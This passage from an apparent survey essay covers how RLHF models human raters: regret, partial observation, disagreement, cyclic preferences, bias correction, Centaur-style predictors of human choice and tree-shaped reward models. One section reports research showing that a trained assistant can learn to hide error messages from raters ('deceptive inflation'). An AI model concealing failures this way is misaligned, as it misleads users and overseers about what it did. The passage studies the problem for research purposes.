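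Developers who ignore regret may still get a good policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learned "reward" for each action is then the negative of its regret, called the optimal advantage. For the walker, that is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. This is potential shaping with V* as the potential, so the walker still heads for the goal, which may help explain why the usual model works as well as it does. But V* is specific to one environment. If someone moves the goal, the learned reward still sends the walker to the old location, whereas a plain penalty of one point per step would send it to the new one.

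For a chat assistant that gives one complete answer, the choice between these two models makes no difference. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the one with the higher reward also has the lower regret. The choice matters for agents that take many steps when raters see only part of a run.

### What the rater can see

Raters may also miss part of what happened within the run they are judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. In their model, a rater receives observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about which run s really took place, and estimates the run's value by averaging over that belief:

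Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where G is the true return. The rater then chooses between runs as in the Bradley–Terry model, but by Ĝ. Standard RLHF leaves out the belief, so what it learns is Ĝ, or how good a run looks.

Suppose an installation fails. The result is worth −5 to the user if the error message is shown and −6 if it is hidden, because hiding it makes the fault harder to find. A rater who sees an empty log might think it 90 percent likely that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, and 10 percent likely that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values the empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The reward model scores hiding the error 4.4 points above showing it, and the policy learns to hide errors, even though the rater made no careless mistake and allowed for a hidden failure.

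Lang and colleagues prove that when a policy is best by the learned reward but not by the true one, raters must either overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best policy or underestimate it less, provided that each state always produces the same observation. This is because training selected the policy for how it looks, so it looks at least as good as the truly best policy despite being worse. They call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification if the agent gives up real reward to achieve it, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work. These definitions concern only the raters' errors and do not require the policy to intend to deceive.

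One fix is to include the rater's belief in the human model, so that the learner searches for a return function G that explains the choices when averaged over that belief. Lang and colleagues show in small experiments that this can improve the policy, and they prove that the method tolerates small errors in the assumed belief. But it requires knowing what the rater would infer from every possible observation. Even then, the comparisons may not determine the return. If two runs always look the same to raters, and raters always give them the same relative odds, the raters' choices reveal only a weighted average of the two runs' returns. The ambiguity disappears in some environments, but in others it is large enough to permit an arbitrarily bad policy.

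The problem would also disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because the learned reward would then score policies correctly on average. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, but the result suggests that telling raters more about the agent could help even if they can't watch everything it does.

### What the rater expects of the agent

Regret is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends, but a rater may expect much less. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A rater who prefers the cliff road because they overestimate the car's driving may train it to take that road and drive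 off the edge.

Their model keeps the regret formula but replaces V* and Q* with the values the agent would achieve under the policy that the rater imagines it following. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should imagine a policy close to the best one the agent could reach through this training, which may be far from perfect. In a simplified setting with error-free comparisons of single steps, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained policy's value by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 10δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

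The test used a small grid with cliffs, simulated raters, and agents that made a fixed share of their moves at random. When half the moves were random, the agent averaged −7.36 points if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater expected no random moves. An agent that made no random moves averaged 7.92 points with a rater who expected none, but only 3.47 with one who expected half. Accurate expectations did not always help, since agents with 10 percent random moves did better when the rater expected none.

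The evidence from people is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a simulated car driving well and another a car drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one. The people who had seen the crashes favoured caution more (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no such video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

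Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters unselected recordings of the current policy between rounds of training. This takes less work than estimating each rater's beliefs, and it fits a process that already alternates between collecting comparisons and training. They warn that a developer could use the same method to hide the agent's failures and steer the ratings, so the recordings have to be representative.

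### Raters who disagree

Developers normally pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the rater's identity as hidden context, which affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives.

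Training adjusts each answer's reward until the model predicts as many wins for it as it actually had. Answers with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual win totals. Those totals don't show who voted for an answer or how much they cared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. On average the mention is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so the reward model penalises it. The minority's stronger preference doesn't change this. Under the usual human model, people with more at stake choose more consistently, but each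 person still has only one vote per comparison.

Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 51 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but the reward model puts B first. This is because A wins 51 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 49 percent of those against A and all of those against C, for an average of 74.5 percent. If A's supporters now pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 49 percent and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences like this.

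Their fix, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The range was wider where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken response.

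A wide spread shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view. If 60 percent of comparisons favour A, then 60 percent of raters may always prefer A, or every rater may prefer it 60 percent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Developers who record who made each comparison can instead give the reward model the rater's identity and learn a separate reward for each person or group. Each person must then supply enough comparisons to learn from. If everyone will use the same policy, the developers must still decide how to weigh one person's reward against another's. Developers who pool the comparisons also weigh raters against each other, by Borda count, usually without having chosen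 that method.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Any single score puts the answers in an order, so it presupposes, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, that preferences are transitive. Pooled preferences may not be. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show why no reward function can fit. In a Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the reward gaps around any cycle sum to zero. The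 best-fitting model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

A larger reward model doesn't solve this. Before scoring an answer, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers, and two answers with the same list get the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable part of the model's error is the sum of two terms. The first comes from treating different answers as identical and shrinks as the lists become more detailed. The second comes from cycles and tends to grow, because a more detailed model can tell apart more of the answers that form them. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often lowest for lists of intermediate length.

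The alternative is to give up the single score. The General Preference Model, an earlier proposal, represents each answer as a vector and computes a preference directly from each pair of vectors. In two dimensions, the answers are points on a circle, and the score for A over B is a constant times the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart, a constant of 0.8 gives each a score of 0.69 over the next, which is exactly the two-thirds preference in the example. But now suppose everyone prefers a fourth answer, D, to the other three. D would need A, B and C all to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and they are too spread out for that. More dimensions solve this case, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room for such a winner. They therefore add an ordinary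 reward back in:

score(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + vₐᵀ W v_b

where vₐ and v_b are the two vectors and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B trade places. D can then win by having a high r, while the last term handles the cycle.

With Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23 percent. Huang and colleagues emphasise the gains on questions with several equally good answers, which differ from cycles. The benchmark therefore shows little about how common cycles are in real preference data or how much harm they do.

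Without a single score, there may be no best answer to train the policy towards. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual substitute, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, because any fixed answer would lose to one of the others two times out of three. The human model doesn't determine whether an assistant should answer at random when its users are split.

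### Correcting for known biases

Disagreement between people is different from error. If raters have a systematic bias, developers may want to remove its effect rather than model it more accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour is not enough to separate a person's biases from their goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) still tried to learn the biases from many similar tasks. Their methods either used some known rewards or assumed that the person is close to optimal.

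Their learner used a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged how often their moves would fail. Each type also had a version that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise. When the learner had access to tasks with known rewards, planning with the inferred reward earned 89.5 percent of the possible reward, averaged over all the demonstrators. Using the same network but assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 79.7 percent, and assuming optimality earned 67.0 percent. A learner with neither known rewards nor an initial assumption of near-optimality earned almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility result.

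Learning the bias reduced performance considerably, because the network was a poor planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 percent of the possible reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planner. The exact algorithm also did better on every biased demonstrator that acted without noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. It did very badly on some of the noisy ones, earning less than 10 percent in two cases. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers need something between learning everything from data and assuming a fixed model. Better planning networks would make learning the bias more competitive, but it would still require known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator is competent.

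Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take such a middle way, using what psychologists already know about particular biases. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and β then varies from one comparison to the next:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias it takes to discount a choice, and k sets how sharply the discount begins. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. A comparison with β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model. D depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common error on a tricky question keeps their full influence.

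Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the varying β gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time. The same model was correct 42.4 percent of the time before this training, and less than 2 percent of the time after training on the same ratings with a fixed β.

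These results depend heavily on the judging model. When three quarters of the ratings favour the biased answer, the better answer can get the higher reward only if its β is more than three times as large, so the judge has to overrule the majority. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also needed questions with known answers to set θ and k. They acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human choices to discount risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be unreliable. This defence is reasonable for questions about probability, which have correct answers, but much weaker for preferences such as one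 for long answers, where the dispute is about whether there is a bias at all.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

Developers can also keep a simple human model and get people to behave more like it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to get people to compare clips by either total reward or regret: displaying that quantity next to each clip, training people to follow the chosen model, and rewording the question. Rewording the question is the easiest, but it had a significant effect only for some combinations of model and setting. Displaying the quantities is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

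One objection to training raters this way is that it changes the judgments developers set out to measure. One reply is that it changes only how people express what they want, and that untrained raters are also influenced by how a question is worded. This reply is most convincing for regret, because the training asks people to consider where a clip is leading, which many already do. It is less convincing for totals. Someone trained to count only the points in each clip would be indifferent between the walker who approaches the goal and the one who walks away, so the training would remove useful information from their answers. Agreement between raters and model is therefore a poor measure of success, because developers can increase it by training people to ignore whatever the model leaves out.

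The objection is strongest when people have not yet decided what they want. In the delivery game there was a correct reward, and a trained rater could report it more or less accurately. Raters judging an essay or advice may form their view while answering, and if they do, the instructions on how to judge will help determine what they value.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | What developers need besides pairwise comparisons | Main evidence |
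|---|---|---|
| Regret | The best achievable total from each state, for every candidate reward | 1,812 human comparisons in one game |
| Partial observation | What raters saw and what they inferred from it | Proofs and small simulations |
| Beliefs about the agent | What raters expect the agent to be able to do | 138 people comparing clips of driving, and simulations |
| Distribution of scores | Nothing to detect disagreement; rater identities or longer rankings to trace it | A proof and chat preference data |
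| Cyclic preferences | Comparisons that complete a loop, such as A–B, B–C and C–A | Synthetic data and benchmarks |
| Learned biases | Tasks with known rewards, or an assumption of near-optimal behaviour | Simulated demonstrators |
| Varying β | A judge that can recognise the bias, and some questions with known answers | Simulated ratings |
| Influencing raters | The chance to train or instruct people before they judge | Experiments with people |

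Some of these requirements conflict. Rankings of three or more answers help to separate different types of rater, and InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine at a time. But a person who has to put answers in order cannot report any cycles in their own preferences. Showing raters more of the agent's behaviour makes their beliefs more accurate, but takes time they could spend on more comparisons.

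It can also be hard to tell which correction to the human model is needed for a dataset. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, the other third may have made random errors, wanted something different, or missed a fault in B. The usual model fits the same reward gap in every case. To tell these cases apart, developers would need to know who made each choice, what they saw on screen, and whether they would choose the same way again. The first two are easy to record at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

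## How well human decisions can be predicted

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently, so even a perfect reward model would mispredict some of their choices. It would make more errors on pairs where people are more evenly split.

### Raters and reward models

In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who supplied the training comparisons agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed about 77 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72 percent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 70 percent of those made by the group left out, so most of what they learned carried over to new raters.

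A model may be able to score higher than the rate at which raters agree with one another, but *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats that rate as the upper limit for its 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts judged each pair and agreed 71.4 percent of the time, while the paper's model predicted 65.7 percent of choices. The paper concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

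But a model can beat the agreement rate. Suppose that a share p of raters, more than half, prefers answer A. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

while a model that always predicts A is right with probability p, which is at least as high. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, agreement of 71.4 percent means that p is about 83 percent, and so is the best possible score. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible score would be only 71.4 percent. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can have. The model for research reports may have had 6 points left to gain, or 17. If the test took the majority vote of the three experts as the right answer, it may have had as many as 26, because a majority is easier to predict than one person. Developers would need many more judgments of each pair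 to narrow this range.

Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. The same experts agreed more about reports on law than about reports on the arts. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, includes pairs in which one clip is worse for a known reason, such as coming from a weaker generator. People chose the expected answer in 84 to 100 percent of these pairs, depending on the type of flaw, and matched it more often than the best of nine reward models for every type. When people compared clips from several trained generators, they agreed with one another only 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had guessed.

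Some disagreement disappears when people discuss their judgments. The three annotators who ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63 percent of the time at first and about 85 percent after discussing the cases where they differed. Some had probably missed things that others saw, though people also give way to confident colleagues.

Recent reward models vary a good deal in how well they predict real votes. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on human votes between chatbot answers, leaving out ties:

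| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model correct | Public model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |
| Generic | 376 | 74% | 60% |

Both models had to predict the same votes, so human disagreement cannot explain gaps of up to 17 points between them. The public model was far below the highest score possible on those votes, which is unknown.

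Developers more often compare reward models on benchmarks with a fixed right answer for each question. Across 17 reward models, scores on one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on another test of correctness and 0.89 with scores on a test of human preferences. A model that does well on the benchmark will therefore usually predict people's preferences better than its rivals, but the benchmark score does not measure how often those predictions are right.

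### Choices between gambles

Raters of essays and research reports see long texts, and nobody knows which parts they read. Psychologists have cleaner data from experiments on risky choice, in which people choose between gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 such problems. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Its results also showed that the value people put on an outcome varies with the context in ways that no theory had formalised. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option the same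 score whatever it is compared with.

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019, published in a journal in 2025), Plonsky and colleagues argue that psychological theory can still help machine-learning systems predict human decisions. In their setting, the best predictions came from combining the two. One of their theories, BEAST, assumes that people weigh an estimate of each gamble's average payoff together with a few outcomes they imagine. The machine-learning system takes quantities from the theory as inputs and learns from data how much each one matters. They suggest that many better-known findings are less useful for prediction because behavioural scientists look for striking effects and so end up studying uncommon situations.

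A theory can also supply training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) first trained models on BEAST's predictions for 20,000 artificial problems, then on a much smaller set of real choices between gambles described in words.

### Centaur

These models predict one kind of decision. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model built to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be written out as text. The researchers transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, into a dataset called Psych-101. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict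 only the choices in the transcripts. They did this by training added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

They measured error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual response, which is also the loss that reward models minimise. They held back a tenth of the participants for the main test. Further tests used experiments absent from the training data.

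| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Older cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story (magic carpets for spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar game with three options in place of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new field | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

On new people, Centaur's error of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the older models. Centaur beat the older models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had an older model to compare it with. In the three-option game, the older model did little better than guessing, which would give an error of 1.10.

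The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, while psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately. Centaur can use the earlier part of a session to adjust to the person, so some of its margin may come from that adjustment and not from a better general account of how people choose.

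### Does it use the task?

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use that pattern to predict what they choose next without understanding the experiment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the older models even when it was given no task. On other tasks, it lost to the older models when Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices.

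Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time, Centaur still beat the older models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted best with the original text, and the order to answer J is a doubtful test because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do, and the transcript plainly showed that the participant was not answering J every time.

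Oh and Gobet repeated these tests on eight smaller models, which they had trained on the same data. They averaged the scores over 27 experiments, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the model's performance with the full text. The models scored 0.84 without instructions. When Oh and Gobet kept the layout of every trial but replaced its content with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", the score fell to −0.12. With only the choice history, it was −0.26. Scores below zero are worse than guessing, so part of the loss probably came from the altered text being unlike the training data. But a model that ignored the content would have scored the same without it. Xie and Zhu's finding about choice history held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

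*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, by an independent group (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026), tested Centaur itself on a new subject, using nine earlier studies in which people had read computer code and judged it or answered questions about it. Centaur matched people's answers more closely than the original Llama did, relied less on people's earlier responses, and gained more from information about the task. Together, these results make it unlikely that Centaur relies only on a shortcut, though it probably uses one where one is available.

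### Does it behave like a person?

Predicting someone's next choice from their real record is easier than generating a whole session of choices. Suppose a player usually picks the better of two slot machines and switches once, when the odds reverse. The rule "same as last time" predicts nearly every choice, but if it had to generate the choices itself, it would never switch. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game, feeding its own choices back to it, and in some runs it never adapted to the reversal. In this game, they compared it with a standard learning model, not with people. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

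They also used a game in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this pattern, although the game was in its training data. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game and won 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. One group summarised behaviour with a fitted measure of exploration, and the other used the share of best choices at each stage. This difference may explain some of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

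Other critics object that Centaur can do things people cannot. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's.

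Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether matching human behaviour shows that a model works as people do. On one well-known learning task, other language models fit human behaviour almost as well as Centaur without training on the task, once the researchers gave them information about its structure. If quite different systems fit human behaviour about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that any of them works as people do.

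The Centaur team has answered only parts of this. When the model came out, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that it did not yet offer a theory of the mind. Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but had received no response when the article was published. The closest thing to a reply is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On new tasks from Psych-201, Centaur again predicted people better than its base model did, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average. The test did not address how Centaur behaves when it runs alone.

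### Smaller models and how to use them

Centaur's size matters little for the experiments it trained on. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. A model with 0.6 billion matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants, if fine-tuning could adjust enough added parameters. More data of the same kind also brought diminishing gains.

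Model size mattered again on 18 experiments outside the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly had errors between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on new ones. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model on the new experiments. A developer predicting how people rate chatbot answers would be working far outside this training data.

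Oh and Gobet propose using their models not as theories but to estimate a noise ceiling, which is how well anyone could predict a given experiment. If a theory falls well short of it, people are behaving in some regular way that the theory leaves out. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) say that before drawing conclusions about the mind, researchers should also state in advance how a model's output corresponds to a human measure, and compare several models to find out which features produce the fit. They also recommend looking beyond the average, because usually only a few conditions in an experiment distinguish rival theories, and a model can fit well overall while failing in those.

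### Predicting a choice and knowing what someone wanted

Even if these models could predict everything a person would do, we would still have to work out what that person wants. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, imagined having a complete table of what a person would do in any situation and asked for a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Nobody knows how to solve this problem, even with unlimited data. The table includes the person's mistakes but doesn't mark them as mistakes.

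A machine that only needs to do as well as a person can copy the person's choices. To do better, it has to identify the person's mistakes, which requires a model of how the person makes them. We cannot choose that model by how well it predicts behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that very different combinations of goals and errors produce the same behaviour.

According to The New York Times, Centaur tended to answer logic questions correctly when people did and to fail on the ones they found hard. A perfect predictor of people's answers would give the wrong answer wherever most people do. The predictions alone don't show that people were trying to answer correctly, which we know only because we know what a logic test is for.

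Gambles are harder because there is no correct answer to check choices against. Many people take a sure $1,000 over a gamble with a larger average payoff. They may dislike risk, or they may be misjudging the gamble. An assistant managing their savings should respect a dislike of risk and perhaps correct a misjudgment, but it can't work out which to do from a network's prediction of the choice, even a perfect one.

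Reward models have the same problem. If raters overlook false statements, a reward model that perfectly predicts their choices will not penalize the policy for making such statements. Predicting the same choices more accurately cannot fix this, but collecting different choices might. The annotators of *DeepResearch RewardBench* changed some of their rankings after discussion, and most people would trust the later rankings more as a guide to which report was better. Trusting them more assumes that people make fewer mistakes in considered judgments, which is a fairly safe assumption.

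### What good predictors could still do

One use of predicting human decisions is to simulate raters, so that developers can test a way of collecting feedback before they pay for it. Binz and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that training a language model to be a chat assistant, the obvious choice for simulating raters, makes it worse at predicting people. The effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they appeared in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions of that individual.

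Simulated raters may also fail in ways that an average doesn't show. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players pressed buttons to find the one that most often showed red. Several models with extended reasoning were as good as people at drawing a conclusion from the results, but all of them were worse at choosing which button to press next. A simulated rater might similarly weigh the facts it has much as a person would, but choose different facts to check.

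Predictors can also show where a simple model of human decisions goes wrong. In 2025, Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. They used a language model to generate a rule, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted as well as Centaur and is easy to interpret. Reward designers could test Boltzmann rationality in the same way.

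Shah, Gundotra and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to separate bias from preference, and Psych-101 contains many such tasks. But Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across several experiments, so researchers can't use them to check whether an individual's errors carry over from one task to another.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that Centaur or a model like it improves a learned reward. The nearest evidence of a gain from psychology comes from a much simpler model, which uses how long people take to choose. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random noise until it reaches a threshold a. Its average speed v is proportional to the difference in value between the options. In suitable units,

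P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with people who set a higher threshold choosing more consistently. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time = v / a

Decision times are most useful when nearly everyone agrees. With a threshold of 1, doubling v from 2.3 to 4.6 raises the share choosing A only from 99 to 99.99 percent, a change that would take thousands of comparisons to detect, but the average decision time falls by half, from 0.43 to 0.22.

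*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites earlier work in which recording decision times alongside choices substantially reduced the data needed to learn preferences. That work assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features and that the learner could pick which comparisons to ask for. The paper points out that neither assumption usually holds when developers train large generative models. Developers would also have to separate the time a rater spends reading two long answers from the time spent deciding between them. A rater who quickly picks the longer answer out of habit would appear to have a strong preference for it.

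## Reading what a learned reward function rewards

A reward model can predict human choices well and still reward the wrong things. One way to check is to train a policy on it and watch how the agent behaves. But training takes a lot of compute, and if the agent behaves badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training. Reading the reward function first would be quicker. This is hard with a neural network, so some researchers have replaced the network with a model that a person can follow.

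### Rewards in the form of a tree

A decision tree sorts each moment of behaviour by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car is within a certain distance of its goal. Every moment ends up in one of the tree's final groups, called leaves, and each leaf has a single reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, grow such trees from pairwise comparisons in four steps:

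1. Give each recorded run a score, choosing the scores that best explain which runs people preferred.
2. Divide each run's score equally among its time steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of all the time steps that fall in it.
3. Split a leaf in two, at the variable and threshold that make the shares within each new leaf most alike. Repeat until the tree reaches a maximum size.
4. Merge the leaves again one pair at a time, and keep the version that best balances predicting the comparisons against staying small.

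Suppose two runs last 10 steps each. The preferred run scores 10 and spends 8 steps near the goal, while the other scores −10 and spends 1 step there. Each step's share of the score is 1 in the preferred run and −1 in the other. The leaf for being near the goal gets a reward of (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78, and the leaf for being far away gets (2 − 9)/11 = −0.64.

Dividing the score equally is crude, because anything that often happens in good runs gets some of the credit. This caused a failure in RoboCar, a task in which a simulated car has to drive to a goal. Bewley and Lecue collected about 600 comparisons per task from 62 people, and the resulting tree for RoboCar had eight leaves. The highest reward, 0.61 per step, was for being at the goal, as intended. But the tree also penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line, and inside the corridor it gave up to 0.25 per step for facing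 away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily. Most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead, so the tree rewarded a feature that was common in good runs but wasn't the reason they were good.

The tree also shows why training did not correct this. Bewley and Lecue compare two late episodes, both in the top tenth by the learned reward. In one, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps at the goal, and its leaf rewards add up to about 63 points. In the other, it drove straight ahead throughout, with the goal behind it, and its leaf rewards still add up to about 51.

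In a spacecraft-landing task, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In a second attempt, the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the agent landed softly.

### What readable trees cost

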